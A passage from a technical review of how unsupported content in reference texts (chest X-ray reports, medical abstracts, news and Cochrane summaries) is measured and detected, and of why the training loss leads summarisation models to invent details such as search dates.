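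Their alternative changes the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, and leaves its weights alone. They took pairs of reports for the same image, one with comparisons and one without, and recorded how the activations differed. They grouped the differences by the kind of finding, such as "improved", "worsened" or "unchanged", and computed the main direction of difference in each group. They made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. This is meant to cancel out the clinical content, which varies between groups, and leave only the tendency to make comparisons. While the model writes a report, the method pushes its activations away from the average direction.

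This may not isolate the habit of comparing, because making the directions perpendicular removes from each one whatever it shares with those before it. On MIMIC-CXR, the method still lowered a classifier's average estimate of the probability that a report refers to an earlier examination from 0.237 to 0.189, or about a fifth. A score for how accurately the reports identified 14 kinds of finding rose from 0.224 to 0.321. These results are for one model, BiomedGPT, and Li, Liu and colleagues found that a model with a different design was harder to steer. One advantage of the method is that a hospital could switch it off whenever an earlier scan is available.

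### Supplying the earlier scans

The other option is to give the model the information the radiologist had. Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues (2024), in *MAIRA-2*, trained a model that can receive the earlier scan, its report, and the Comparison section, which indicates whether the radiologist consulted earlier studies. They also trained a version without any of these inputs to measure their effect. They tested both versions on 2,181 examinations of patients who had an earlier scan, and used another language model to detect comparisons in the output. This detector was 98% accurate when checked on 100 MIMIC-CXR reports.

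| Earlier scan, its report and Comparison section in training | The same inputs in testing | Reports that mention a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 85.6% |
| Yes | No | 38.6% |
| No | No | 75.8% |

Radiologists made a comparison with an earlier scan in 91.8% of their reports on these examinations. The model that never received an earlier scan still made such comparisons in about three quarters of its reports. The model trained with earlier scans did so about half as often when Bannur and colleagues withheld them. It had apparently learned to make comparisons mainly when it had an earlier scan to use. This is better evidence about the cause than the Cochrane outputs, because both models trained on reports full of comparisons but differed in whether their inputs could support those comparisons.

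All of these patients had an earlier scan, so a comparison in the output could be correct by chance, but it would still be unfaithful because the model had no access to that scan. The model also seems to rely partly on a shortcut. When it received the Comparison section but not the earlier scan or report, 72.9% of its reports mentioned a comparison. Bannur and colleagues suggest that the model uses the section as a cue for whether to write about change, and needs the earlier image to describe the change correctly.

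The same pattern appears when a different input is missing. Many chest examinations include a side view, which radiologists often mention in their reports. Bannur and colleagues trained one model without the side view or the report section describing how the images were taken. It mentioned a side view in 36.1% of its reports, about as often as the radiologists did (35.6%). A model trained with these inputs but tested without them mentioned one in only 5.1%.

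The remaining 38.6% is harder to explain, but the training data may still have contained many unsupported comparisons. About half of the training examples came from a private collection with no earlier scans, and if radiologists made comparisons in those reports, the model would have learned to make them without an earlier scan.

The model trained with earlier scans and tested without them wrote fewer invented comparisons, but its reports agreed less well with the radiologists' than those of the model that had never had earlier scans. The reference supported 45.5% of its sentences, compared with 50.6% for the other model. Its reports also shared fewer words with the references, probably in part because nearly all the references contain comparisons. But the model also identified the 14 kinds of finding less accurately, which suggests that it had come to depend on the earlier scans.

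A later experiment found a similar reduction without a consistent loss of accuracy. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) finetuned two versions of MedGemma-4B, a medical model from Google, one with a single image as the source and the other with additional context. The context included other views, the reason for the examination, the imaging technique and up to two earlier studies. They then tested both versions without the context and counted the reports that contained at least one of 33 words or phrases that suggest a comparison.

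The share fell from 22.9% to 10.7% in the findings section, which describes what the image shows, and from 43.8% to 25.8% in the impression, the short conclusion at the end. Clinical accuracy scores without context ranged from about one point lower to three points higher than those of the version trained on single images. The word list includes "increased" and "developing", which can also describe a single image, so the true rates of invented comparisons are probably lower. Because Kang and colleagues added several kinds of context at once, the reduction may not be due to the earlier studies alone.

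None of these repairs removed all invented comparisons. Their results are hard to rank because the researchers used different models, patients and ways of counting. Supplying the earlier scan has a clear advantage over the other repairs because it gives the model a basis for making the comparison correctly. It works only where the hospital's records contain the scan and the dataset builder can link it to the right patient.

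### Abstracts that disagree with their articles

Many datasets of scientific summaries use an article's abstract as the reference and its body as the source. Medical researchers were checking abstracts against articles long before anyone trained models on them, because doctors may read only the abstract. Pitkin, Branagan and Burmeister (1999) checked 264 abstracts from six general medical journals. They counted an abstract as deficient if it gave data that differed from the data in the body or did not appear there. Between 18% and 68% of the abstracts were deficient, depending on the journal.

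In *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports*, Li, Abbade and colleagues (2017) gathered 17 such studies, including this one. The median level of inconsistency was 39%, with a range of 4% to 78%. The 39% is a poor estimate of unsupported content in abstracts because in 11 of the 17 studies, researchers compared conference abstracts with articles published later, sometimes years later. Many of those differences arose because the study was still going on at the time of the conference. A dataset builder who takes the abstract and body from the same article avoids this problem.

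The remaining six studies are by Pitkin and colleagues, Harris and colleagues (2002), Ward and colleagues (2004), Boutron and colleagues (2010), Ochodo and colleagues (2013) and Lehmen and colleagues (2014).

| Study | Abstracts checked | What counted as a problem | Share of abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitkin | 264 in general medicine | Data that differ from the article or are absent from it | 18% to 68% by journal |
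| Harris | 400 in psychology | Claims that conflict with the article or are absent from it | 13% |
| Ward | 243 in pharmacy | Absent data, inaccuracies, misplaced information, breaches of journal instructions | 61% |
| Boutron | 72 of trials with no significant main result | Spin | 58% in the conclusions |
| Ochodo | 126 of studies of diagnostic tests | Only the best results, or conclusions stronger than the article's | 23% |
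| Lehmen | 40 on spinal surgery | Data that conflict with the article or are absent from it, or missing negative results | 75% |

These figures combine four problems. Suppose an article reports that a drug failed to lower blood pressure in 200 patients and that 30 of them had side effects. If the abstract says the patients' average age was 54, and the article never gives an average age, the statement is unsupported. If the abstract reports 20 patients with side effects, the article contradicts it. If the abstract does not mention side effects, it leaves out something important, but everything in it may still be supported. If the abstract dwells on a small group of patients who improved, it puts a favourable spin on the results, even though the article may contain every number the abstract uses.

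Only the average age is unsupported but not contradicted. The distinction matters for training because an abstract that leaves out side effects may teach a model to leave them out too, and an abstract with spin may teach it to be too optimistic, but neither necessarily teaches it to add unsupported facts. Spin can itself be unsupported, as when an abstract recommends a test for routine use but the article only calls it promising. Li, Abbade and colleagues also note that an article can contain the same spin as its abstract, in which case the two are consistent.

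Harris and colleagues and Ward and colleagues both use "omission" for information that is in the abstract but missing from the article. Most people who evaluate summaries would take the word to mean the opposite, information that the summary leaves out.

Of the six studies, the review gives a separate figure for data absent from the article only for Ward and colleagues, who found such data in 25% of the pharmacy abstracts. In the psychology journals the share was at most 13%, a figure that also includes contradictions. These two results suggest that a substantial minority of abstracts contain something unsupported, though the evidence is old and covers few fields. They aren't directly comparable with the 59% of reference sentences in MIMIC-III because they count whole abstracts, and an abstract with one unsupported number may be well supported otherwise.

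Asking authors to be more careful may not help much. Li, Abbade and colleagues cite a trial in which instructing authors on how to make the data in their abstracts accurate brought no real improvement. The rate of unsupported information could also be higher in a training dataset than in the journals. A person checking an abstract can look for a number in the article's tables and figures, but if the dataset builder keeps only the running text, a number that appears only in a table becomes unsupported.

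## How common unsupported content is, and what the counts measure

Published figures for unsupported content in references range from 7% to 83%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted. The 7% is the share of tokens that are unsupported in doctors' discharge instructions, while the 83% is the share of XSum references that contain any unsupported content, even a single name, date or number.

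### Published figures, by unit

Flores and Cohan took the first 100 test examples from each of five datasets and counted the references that contained at least one unsupported entity. The datasets were Cochrane, XSum, CNN/DailyMail and two sets of simplified sentences, MedEasi and ASSET. MedEasi draws on Wikipedia and the Merck Manuals, a medical reference work. ASSET consists of general sentences that ten annotators rewrote.

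Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, had three crowd workers judge whether each WikiBio reference contained only information that a reader could infer from the fact box, and took the majority vote. By this test, 62% of the references contained extra information. One reference describes Michael Dahlquist as a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm, but his fact box does not mention the band. The workers agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.30 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement), because they had different ideas of what a reader can reasonably infer. For example, a birthplace of Paris suggests that someone is French, but there could be exceptions (Filippova, 2020, *Controlled Hallucinations*).

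For *Tackling Hallucinations in Neural Chart Summarization*, Obaid ul Islam, Škrjanec and colleagues (2023) read 50 reference summaries of charts from the statistics website Statista. Twenty of the summaries contained information that was not in the chart.

*mFACE* (2022) used a natural language inference classifier to check XL-Sum's training references in 45 languages. The classifier accepted 69% of the Japanese references but 28% of the Punjabi ones, and it accepted more than half in just three languages. Some of this variation may come from the classifier, which could be less reliable in some languages.

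Other researchers count entities. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) introduced several such measures, including source precision, the fraction of a summary's entities that also appear in its source. In *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*, Xiao and Carenini (2022) calculated source precision for the references in two news datasets and two scientific ones, PubMed and arXiv, which pair articles with their abstracts.

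The smallest unit counted is the token. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) reports that the passages the two medical students marked in the MIMIC-IV discharge instructions make up 7.33% of the tokens.

| Unit | Corpus | Method | Share unsupported | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | ASSET | Entity software, 100 references | 14% | Flores and Cohan |
| Reference | Chart summaries | Human reading, 50 references | 40% | Obaid ul Islam and colleagues |
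| Reference | WikiBio | Majority vote of three workers | 62% | Dhingra and colleagues |
| Reference | Cochrane | Entity software, 100 references | 68% | Flores and Cohan |
| Reference | CNN/DailyMail | Entity software, 100 references | 74% | Flores and Cohan |
| Reference | MedEasi | Entity software, 100 references | 80% | Flores and Cohan |
| Reference | XSum | Entity software, 100 references | 83% | Flores and Cohan |
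| Reference | XL-Sum | Inference classifier | 31% (Japanese) to 72% (Punjabi) | *mFACE* |
| Sentence | MultiCochrane | Human matching, 101 pairs | 28% | Joseph and colleagues |
| Sentence | MIMIC-III | Entity software and BERTScore | 59% | Adams and colleagues |
| Entity | CNN/DailyMail | Entity software | 20% | Xiao and Carenini |
| Entity | PubMed | Entity software | 29% | Xiao and Carenini |
| Entity | XSum | Entity software | 60% | Xiao and Carenini |
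| Entity | arXiv | Entity software | 61% | Xiao and Carenini |
| Token | MIMIC-IV | Human marking, 100 references | 7% | Xiao and colleagues |

Some of these figures are imprecise because the samples are small. If the samples were random, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 58% to 76% for the 100 Cochrane references, 65% to 82% for CNN/DailyMail, and 28% to 54% for the 50 chart summaries. The figures therefore don't show that Cochrane references are cleaner than those in CNN/DailyMail. Flores and Cohan expected Cochrane and ASSET, which they class as human-annotated, to be cleaner than the three datasets they class as web-scraped. ASSET is cleaner, but Cochrane is much closer to the news datasets.

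A high figure can also have different causes. In one MedEasi pair, the source says that Sullivan apparently had no idea who McCartney was, and the reference says that Sullivan blamed ulcers for his illness. Someone simplifying the first sentence would not write the second, so the two were probably paired by mistake. In XSum, the pairing is usually right, but the reference contains an extra detail, such as the name Storm Frank in a report on flooding.

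### How entity matching works

Flores and Cohan's method has four steps:

1. Software for named entity recognition marks the entities in the source and in the reference. They used one program for general text and another for medical text.
2. They keep only dates, numbers and proper nouns, plus medical conditions for Cochrane and MedEasi. Leaving out other types is meant to keep synonyms from causing false alarms.
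3. They look for each of the reference's entities in the source.
4. If any entity is missing, the whole reference counts as noisy.

The reference summary for the bed rest review counts as noisy because its search date is unsupported. Whether it contains other unsupported details doesn't affect the count.

Synonyms can still make a supported statement look unsupported. If an abstract says "hypertension" and the plain language summary says "high blood pressure", a simple match fails. Replacing technical terms is one of the main purposes of a plain language summary, so this error should be more common in Cochrane summaries than in news summaries. Arithmetic can cause the same error, for example when a summary converts a relative risk into a percentage reduction.

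The software also marks ordinary words as entities, such as "disease" and "operation" in the Cochrane references. Flores and Cohan removed these words by hand before counting.

A reader can sometimes infer a statement from a source that shares few words with it. Fillippova scored WikiBio references by word overlap:

score = 1 − (number of different words in the reference that also occur in the source ÷ number of different words in the reference)

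One reference reads "ozren nedoklan was a yugoslav footballer and manager". The fact box lists his clubs and his years as a manager, so a reader can infer both occupations. But if his two names are the only words of the reference that occur in the box, the score is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75, which suggests a very noisy reference.

All of these errors make references look worse than they are. References can also look better than they are, when a false statement contains only supported entities. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a model summary that places a power station in Swansea, which the article mentions as the home of a man in the story. They found that 55 of 2,838 entities in model summaries of XSum articles, or about 2%, misrepresented the source in this way. The figure for references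 could well be lower, since the journalists who wrote them knew the story.

Entity matching can work well for news. Cao and colleagues labelled the entities in 800 model summaries and tested a rule that treats an entity as unsupported if it does not appear in the article. The rule was right for 93% of the entities in their test set. They had left out the 2% of entities that misrepresented the source. The rule would have missed most of these, but including them would have lowered its accuracy only slightly. The result covers only entities, so it does not show how many unsupported statements the rule would miss because they contain no entity.

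### The same corpus under different rules

Several researchers have checked or filtered CNN/DailyMail, and their work shows how much the result depends on the method. *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) describes a filter based on automatic consistency scores. Xiao and Carenini kept only pairs in which every entity in the reference also occurred in the source. Flores and Cohan tried one filter that dropped the whole pair if the reference had an unsupported entity, and another that dropped only the sentence containing it.

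| Rule | Examples | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| No unsupported entity, Flores and Cohan's count | 100 test references | 26% |
| Every entity matched, Xiao and Carenini | 287,113 training pairs | 37% |
| Sufficient consistency score | 287,113 training pairs | 54% |
| No unsupported entity, Flores and Cohan's filter | 287,113 training pairs | 65% |
| At least one sentence left, Flores and Cohan's filter | 287,113 training pairs | 99% |

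A CNN/DailyMail reference usually has several sentences, so a pair can lose one and remain in the dataset. The 99% is therefore not evidence that the data is clean. XSum references have only one sentence, so dropping it leaves nothing to train on. On XSum, the two filters kept almost the same number of pairs, 110,754 and 110,745 out of 204,045.

The gap between 26% and 65% is harder to explain, because Flores and Cohan describe nearly the same rule for both figures. Their counts and their filter results also differ for the other datasets.

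| Dataset | Test references with an unsupported entity | Training pairs dropped for an unsupported entity |
|---|---|---|
| Cochrane | 68% | 93% (3,323 of 3,568) |
| MedEasi | 80% | 39% |
| ASSET | 14% | 9% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 74% | 35% |
| XSum | 83% | 46% |

Common words such as "disease" may explain why the filter rejected 93% of the Cochrane training pairs and kept only 245. Flores and Cohan removed these words by hand from the 100 test references, but doing the same for thousands of training pairs would have been a lot of work. If they left the words in, a reference could fail because it contained "disease" and its source did not. The high rejection rate is therefore probably due more to the software than to the references.

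This cannot explain the other datasets, where the filter dropped fewer pairs than expected from the count. Sampling error is too small to explain most of the gaps. A real difference between the training and test examples is also unlikely, at least for the news data. Xiao and Carenini's filter passed 37% of the CNN/DailyMail training pairs and 34% of the validation pairs, and 21% of both for XSum. These results are closer to Flores and Cohan's count than to their filter's results. Flores and Cohan's filter may have used different entity types or a looser match than the count, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

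### From entities to whole references

Some of the differences between units are a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a reference has n entities and each is unsupported with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that at least one is unsupported is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each entity independently has a 0.1 probability of being unsupported, a reference summary with ten entities has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of containing at least one unsupported entity. A corpus in which nine out of ten entities are supported can therefore have unsupported content in about two thirds of its references.

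The formula also works in reverse. If every Cochrane reference had ten relevant entities, the 68% would mean that about 11% of entities are unsupported. With 20 entities per reference, it would be under 6%. XSum references have only 2.7 entities on average, so the 83% implies that nearly half are unsupported. The two corpora differ much more by this measure than 68% and 83% suggest, because Cochrane references are much longer and have more entities that could be unsupported.

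Real entities aren't independent, and Xiao and Carenini's figures make it possible to see how much this matters.

| Corpus | Entities per reference | Entities found in the source | Fully matched pairs if independent | Fully matched pairs in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 5.9 | 80% | 28% | 37% |
| XSum | 2.7 | 40% | 8% | 21% |
| PubMed | 6.4 | 71% | 11% | 27% |
| arXiv | 6.0 | 39% | 0.4% | 33% |

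In all four corpora, more pairs pass than we would expect if each entity's chance of being unsupported were independent of the others. Unsupported entities seem to cluster, with many in some references and none in others. The number of entities also varies, and a reference with only one or two is more likely to pass. The arXiv abstracts that passed averaged 2.3 entities, compared with 6.0 in the whole dataset.

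As a result, the ranking of two corpora can depend on the unit counted. PubMed looks far cleaner than arXiv by entities, with 29% missing from the source compared with 61% for arXiv. By whole references, arXiv looks slightly cleaner, since 33% of its pairs pass compared with 27% for PubMed. The entity count shows how often a model will train on an unsupported detail, and the whole-reference count shows how many pairs a strict filter would leave.

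The marked passages in the MIMIC-IV discharge instructions cover only 7% of the tokens, but each set of instructions contains 2.86 of them on average. If the passages were spread randomly across the sets, about 94% of the sets would contain at least one.

### Four metrics on 10,000 biomedical abstracts

Newer metrics are designed to score a whole summary against its source instead of looking for missing entities. Paraskevopoulou, Passali and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Less is More*, built PMC-Large, a set of 1.88 million biomedical and life science articles with their abstracts. They used four of the newer metrics to score a sample of 10,000 author-written abstracts against the body of each article.

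AlignScore is a trained model that estimates how well a source supports a summary. SummaC uses natural language inference, in this case with a model trained on biomedical text. FineSurE and G-Eval use a large language model as judge, and Paraskevopoulou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for both. In FineSurE, the judge looks for errors sentence by sentence. In G-Eval, it rates the summary for factual consistency, coherence and relevance, and the score is the average of the three ratings.

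| Metric | Abstracts scored | Lowest tenth is below | Median | Highest tenth starts at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 10,000 | 0.473 | 0.626 | 0.765 |
| SummaC | 10,000 | 0.149 | 0.377 | 0.632 |
| G-Eval | 10,000 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| FineSurE | 5,775 | 0.667 | 0.875 | 1.000 |

These scores use different scales, and most cannot be converted into a share of unsupported content. For example, a median AlignScore of 0.626 does not mean that the article supports 63% of a typical abstract. FineSurE comes closest to a count. If its score is the share of sentences without an error, the median corresponds to seven correct sentences out of eight.

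FineSurE gave a valid result for only 58% of the abstracts. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues suggest it is hard to apply at this scale and to such long inputs. Input length alone probably doesn't explain the failures, because FineSurE gave valid results for about 95% of their finetuned models' summaries of other articles from the same dataset. If the abstracts it failed on differ from the rest, the median could be misleading.

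The metrics also disagree about which abstracts are good. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues measured their agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two metrics put the abstracts in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The highest value was 0.52, between G-Eval and FineSurE. This may overstate how well they measure the same quality, since both rely on the same language model's judgement. AlignScore correlated at 0.29 with FineSurE and 0.23 with G-Eval. SummaC was almost unrelated to the other three, with correlations from −0.04 to 0.07.

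Paraskevopoulou and colleagues conclude that abstracts vary in how well their articles support them. This is very likely true, because older studies compared abstracts with articles by hand and support the same conclusion. The metric scores are weaker evidence for it than the sample size suggests. The metrics agree so little that much of the variation in their scores must come from something other than support, and the study had no human check that could show which metric is most accurate.

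Some scores may also be low because Paraskevopoulou and colleagues removed figures and tables from the articles, which left any number that appears only in a figure or table without support.

### Finding the unsupported words

A score for a whole abstract doesn't show which statement is unsupported. To test whether software can find the exact unsupported words, researchers need text in which experts have marked them. The 100 doctor-written discharge instructions from MIMIC-IV are one of the few public sources of such text.

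Hegselmann and colleagues tested several detectors on them. They measured precision (the share of flagged passages that experts had marked), recall (the share of expert-marked passages that the detector found) and F1, and gave credit for partial overlap.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical entities missing from the source | 7% | 16% | 10% |
| The same, with matching by meaning | 8% | 16% | 11% |
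| GPT-4, instructed to find unsupported passages | 23% | 16% | 19% |
| GPT-4, also given the types of error | 20% | 21% | 20% |

To handle synonyms, matching by meaning treated two terms as equal if their numerical representations were similar enough. This barely helped, since many of the passages the experts marked were not medical entities, and no improvement in entity matching could have found them.

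GPT-4 did about twice as well as entity matching but still missed around four in five of the marked passages. When it also had to name the correct type of error, its F1 fell to 7.5%. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and a current model would probably do better.

Xiao and colleagues took a different approach to the same data in 2026. They ran each set of instructions through a language model twice, once with the account of the hospital stay in front of it and once without. At every token they recorded the model's probabilities and internal activations. One of their measurements is:

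log p(token | account and preceding text) − log p(token | preceding text)

The difference is positive if the account makes the token more probable, and should be close to zero if the account has no bearing on the token. For example, if a Cochrane reference includes a search date but the source contains no dates, the source gives a model little reason to prefer May 2016 to June 2016.

Filippova had used a similar comparison for WikiBio. She trained one model with the fact boxes and another without them, then looked for tokens that the second model gave a higher probability than the first, where the first had predicted a different token. For example, if a box lists someone's profession as writer and the reference says "a french writer", the model with the box predicts "writer" after "a", while the model without it gives "french" a higher probability than the first model does. This method gave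 the Yugoslav footballer's reference a score of zero, which is right for his two occupations but may overlook his nationality, which the box does not mention.

Xiao and colleagues combined up to 886 such measurements and trained a classifier on the experts' labels, holding back a fifth of the cases for testing. They report the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. A random detector would score about 0.07, because 7% of the tokens are unsupported. Their best classifier scored 0.60, with an F1 of 55%. They also adapted eight existing methods for estimating a model's uncertainty, which scored at most 0.13. A model's uncertainty about a word is apparently a weak sign that the source doesn't support it, at least in this kind of text.

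The 55% is not directly comparable with GPT-4's 20%. Xiao and colleagues scored individual tokens, so a long passage counts for more than a short one, while Hegselmann and colleagues scored passages. The classifier also learned from dozens of summaries labelled by the same two people whose labels it then had to predict, while GPT-4 had only a prompt that Hegselmann and colleagues had developed on ten examples. The classifier may do worse on notes from another hospital or with labels from other experts.

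It did worse on 100 summaries that language models had written from the same kind of record. The best score on these summaries was 0.31, although chance was also lower, at 0.02, because the experts had marked fewer tokens.

Detectors that judge whole sentences have an easier task, but they also make many mistakes. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used an inference classifier to remove unsupported sentences from chart summaries, and it handled 69 of 100 summaries correctly. They note that the classifier was built for ordinary language, but their sources were lists of labels and values.

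There is also no perfect standard for judging these detectors. The two medical students disagreed so often that even a third expert would probably score well below an F1 of 100%.

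## What the training loss teaches a model about missing facts

Finetuning applies the same loss to supported and unsupported words. The formula for that loss explains much of what models do when their source doesn't give a search date.

### The wording and the date

For a source x and a reference with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is:

NLL = −Σ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Each term in the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the actual token, given the source and the correct tokens before it. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 adds 4.6 nats.

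Suppose a reference contains the sentence "The evidence is current to May 2016." The loss on this sentence has three parts:

loss = −ln p(the statement starts here) − ln p(the rest of the wording) − ln p(May 2016)

Similar wording occurs in many references, so the model can learn that "to" usually follows "The evidence is current". The date is different. If the source gives no search date, little in it makes May 2016 more likely than June 2016. Let q(d) be the share of currency statements in the training set that have the date d, and p(d) the probability that the model gives to that date. If the source contains no clues, the average loss on the date is:

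average date loss = −Σ q(d) ln p(d)

This sum is lowest when p(d) equals q(d) for every date, so the model achieves the lowest loss by reproducing the distribution of dates in the training set.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that 40% of references have a currency statement, always in the same place and the same words, and that the dates are spread evenly over 12 months and 5 years, giving 60 possible dates.

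| Prediction for the date | Average loss on the date |
|---|---|
| 1/60 for each date | ln 60, or 4.09 nats |
| 90% for one favourite date, the rest spread evenly | 6.28 nats |
| 95% for the correct date, which requires a source that gives it | 0.05 nats |

A confident guess has a higher average loss than an even spread over the 60 possible dates, because the guessed date is right only once in 60 times. Training on other pairs cannot bring the average loss on a new review's date below 4.09 nats.

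The same reasoning applies to whether the model makes the statement at all. The loss is lowest, averaging 0.67 nats per reference, when the model gives the statement a probability of 40%. If the model gave it only 1%, the average loss would be 1.85 nats. The loss on the date would be no lower, because under teacher forcing the model still has to predict the month after the reference's words "current to". Training therefore penalizes leaving out the statement, although that is the faithful choice.

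Some dates are more common than others, and a source can contain clues about a missing date. If it mentions a recently introduced drug, for example, earlier years become less likely. A model can learn to use such clues, which would lower its loss and make its dates more plausible, but the source would still not support a particular month.

### Sampling and greedy decoding

If the model in the example samples each token according to its probabilities, it will write a currency statement in about 400 of 1,000 new summaries. About seven of those will have the correct date.

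At each step, Devaraj and colleagues sampled from only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%. This removes unlikely tokens, but an invented date isn't unlikely where the summary gives a date. In the example, the restriction would exclude just one of the 12 months and none of the years.

Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, can make a model repeat the same date. Suppose the months are still evenly spread but 30% of the statements give the latest year, more than give any other year. A greedy model would write the latest year and the same month every time, unless the source contained a clue to the date. It would be right about once in 40 times, and its consistency might make the date look more trustworthy.

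The second effect of greedy decoding is on how often the currency statement appears. If the other 60% of references all continue the same way at that point, the model always chooses that continuation and never writes the statement. If they continue in several different ways, each found in fewer than 40% of references, the model writes the statement in every summary. A model whose greedy outputs contain no dates may therefore still have learned to write them.

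Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) describe a similar effect with copying in *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*. On CNN/DailyMail, their model gave steadily higher probabilities to references that copy little from the article, but its own summaries still copied much more than the references do. They explain that copied tokens remained the most probable at each step, so these gains did not show in the model's output.

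### Why the model does not write that the date is missing

A careful person who had only the shortened abstract could write "the date of the search is not given". Review authors know when they searched, so they have no reason to write this, and the model has no example of it to learn from.

The loss also discourages the phrase "not given", because any probability the model gives to it has to come from the real dates. Giving it a probability of 10% would raise the loss on every date in the training set by 0.11 nats, and giving it 90% would raise the loss by 2.3 nats. The increase is the same however little information the source contains about the date.

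In the example, 60% of the training references have no currency statement. But the builders cut the search section from every abstract in the Cochrane corpus, so whether a reference gives a date does not depend on whether its source does. The model can therefore learn how often to omit the statement, but not when to omit it. If references gave dates only when their sources did, training would reward the model for checking the source. Bannur and colleagues' chest X-ray model may have learned something like this, since it made far fewer comparisons when it had no earlier scan.

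### Measured losses on the Cochrane corpus

Flores and Cohan measured the loss on real references. They finetuned BART on the Cochrane corpus for one epoch (one pass through the training pairs) and averaged the loss separately for different kinds of token. The last column of the table converts each average loss into the probability that would produce it.

| Tokens in the Cochrane references | Loss before finetuning | Loss after one epoch | Equivalent probability after one epoch |
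|---|---|---|---|
| Outside any entity | 8.62 | 0.67 | 51% |
| Supported entities, in references that also contain an unsupported one | 0.60 | 0.33 | 72% |
| Supported entities, in references with no unsupported ones | 0.52 | 0.27 | 77% |
| Unsupported entities | 2.45 | 1.59 | 20% |

After one epoch, the loss on unsupported entities was still almost five times the loss on supported entities in the same references. This fits the derivation, since a model can copy a supported entity from the source but has to guess an unsupported one. The loss on unsupported entities also fell during training, which is equivalent to the model raising the probability it gave them from 9% to 20%. Since these entities are not in the source, the model probably improved mainly by learning patterns in the references, such as where dates occur and which dates are common.

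The measured 1.59 nats is an average per token over dates, numbers, names and medical conditions, so we should not compare it directly with the 4.09 nats in the example, which is the total for a month and a year. If the month and the year are one token each, the example gives 2.48 nats for the month and 1.61 for the year, or 2.05 per token. The measured average also includes some lay synonyms that the entity check wrongly treats as unsupported, and a model can predict these from the source.

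The loss of 0.67 nats on tokens outside entities is an equally poor guide to the loss on the wording of the currency statement, because most of these tokens belong to other sentences, which an author could phrase in many ways. The loss on "current to" is probably much lower. A direct test of the derivation would measure the loss on the wording, the month and the year separately, and compare the loss on the date with the spread of dates in the training set.

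Some of the values before finetuning also look wrong. BART has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so giving every token the same probability would result in a loss of about 10.8 nats. Flores and Cohan report 19.0 for tokens outside entities in XSum, although their starting model had already been finetuned on XSum. Some detail of the calculation may have inflated these figures. The losses after training look more reasonable, and comparing them with each other is probably safer than comparing them with the first column.

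Averaging the loss over a whole Cochrane reference hides most of the difference between entities. The average loss was 0.65 for references with an unsupported entity and 0.44 for those without. The average reference has 264 tokens, so a date with a loss of 4.09 nats raises the average loss by less than 0.02. This is a problem for loss truncation, which uses the loss of a whole example to determine whether to ignore it.

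The other four datasets show how much the gap between entities can vary.

| Dataset | Supported entities, after one epoch | Unsupported entities, after one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| ASSET | 0.30 | 3.39 |
| MedEasi | 0.44 | 2.07 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 1.45 | 1.84 |
| XSum | 1.35 | 0.95 |

On XSum, the unsupported entities had lower loss than the supported ones. The most likely reason is that the starting model had already trained on these references and learned some of their additions. General knowledge may also help, for example when an article gives only the surname of a well-known politician and the reference gives the full name. The loss measures how well the model predicts a token, and a token can be easy to predict even when the source doesn't support it.

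### When unsupported content appears during training

Goyal and colleagues followed BART and another summarisation model, PEGASUS, through finetuning on XSum and two other news datasets. They saved each model at ten stages, had each saved version summarise 800 articles from each dataset, and used a classifier to find sentences with factual errors. On XSum, errors gradually became more common with training, although the researchers had expected them to become less common.

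After only 10% of the training, BART's summaries already copied about as little from the articles as the references do. Copying then levelled off, while the number of errors continued to rise. Goyal and colleagues attribute the later errors to the model learning the peculiarities and unsupported details of the references. This explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it by training a second model on clean references, and the error counts depend on an automatic classifier.

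They also tracked the probability of individual words in the references. One reference describes a security alert at a political party's offices. The model learned early to predict "package", which is in the article, with high confidence. It learned the unsupported word "Party" later. In general, unsupported tokens had lower probabilities than supported ones throughout training.

The later part of an unsupported phrase may still have a low loss once the first part is in place. One reference calls a rugby player a "flanker", which the article does not. The tokeniser splits this word in two, and "flank" was hard for the model to predict but "er" was easy. In "two-year contract", "two" was hard and "year" was easy. A statement of how current the evidence is works in a similar way, because a date of some kind is almost certain to follow "The evidence is current to".

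The currency statement may be an exception to Goyal and colleagues' finding that models learn unsupported content late in training. The Cochrane models learned to write it in one pass through 3,568 pairs, while XSum has over 200,000 training pairs. A model probably learns a stock sentence repeated across many references much sooner than names and numbers that differ between articles. Stopping training early is therefore less likely to prevent invented search dates than to prevent some of the errors on XSum.

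### Blind guesses on unfamiliar questions

The argument about dates is a special case of a more general hypothesis, which Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested on question answering. They call a finetuning example unfamiliar if the pretrained model does badly on its question. Such a model has little to connect the question with the answer, but it can still lower the loss by learning what answers to unfamiliar questions look like in general. The best such "blind guess" is:

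P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ loss(P, answerᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

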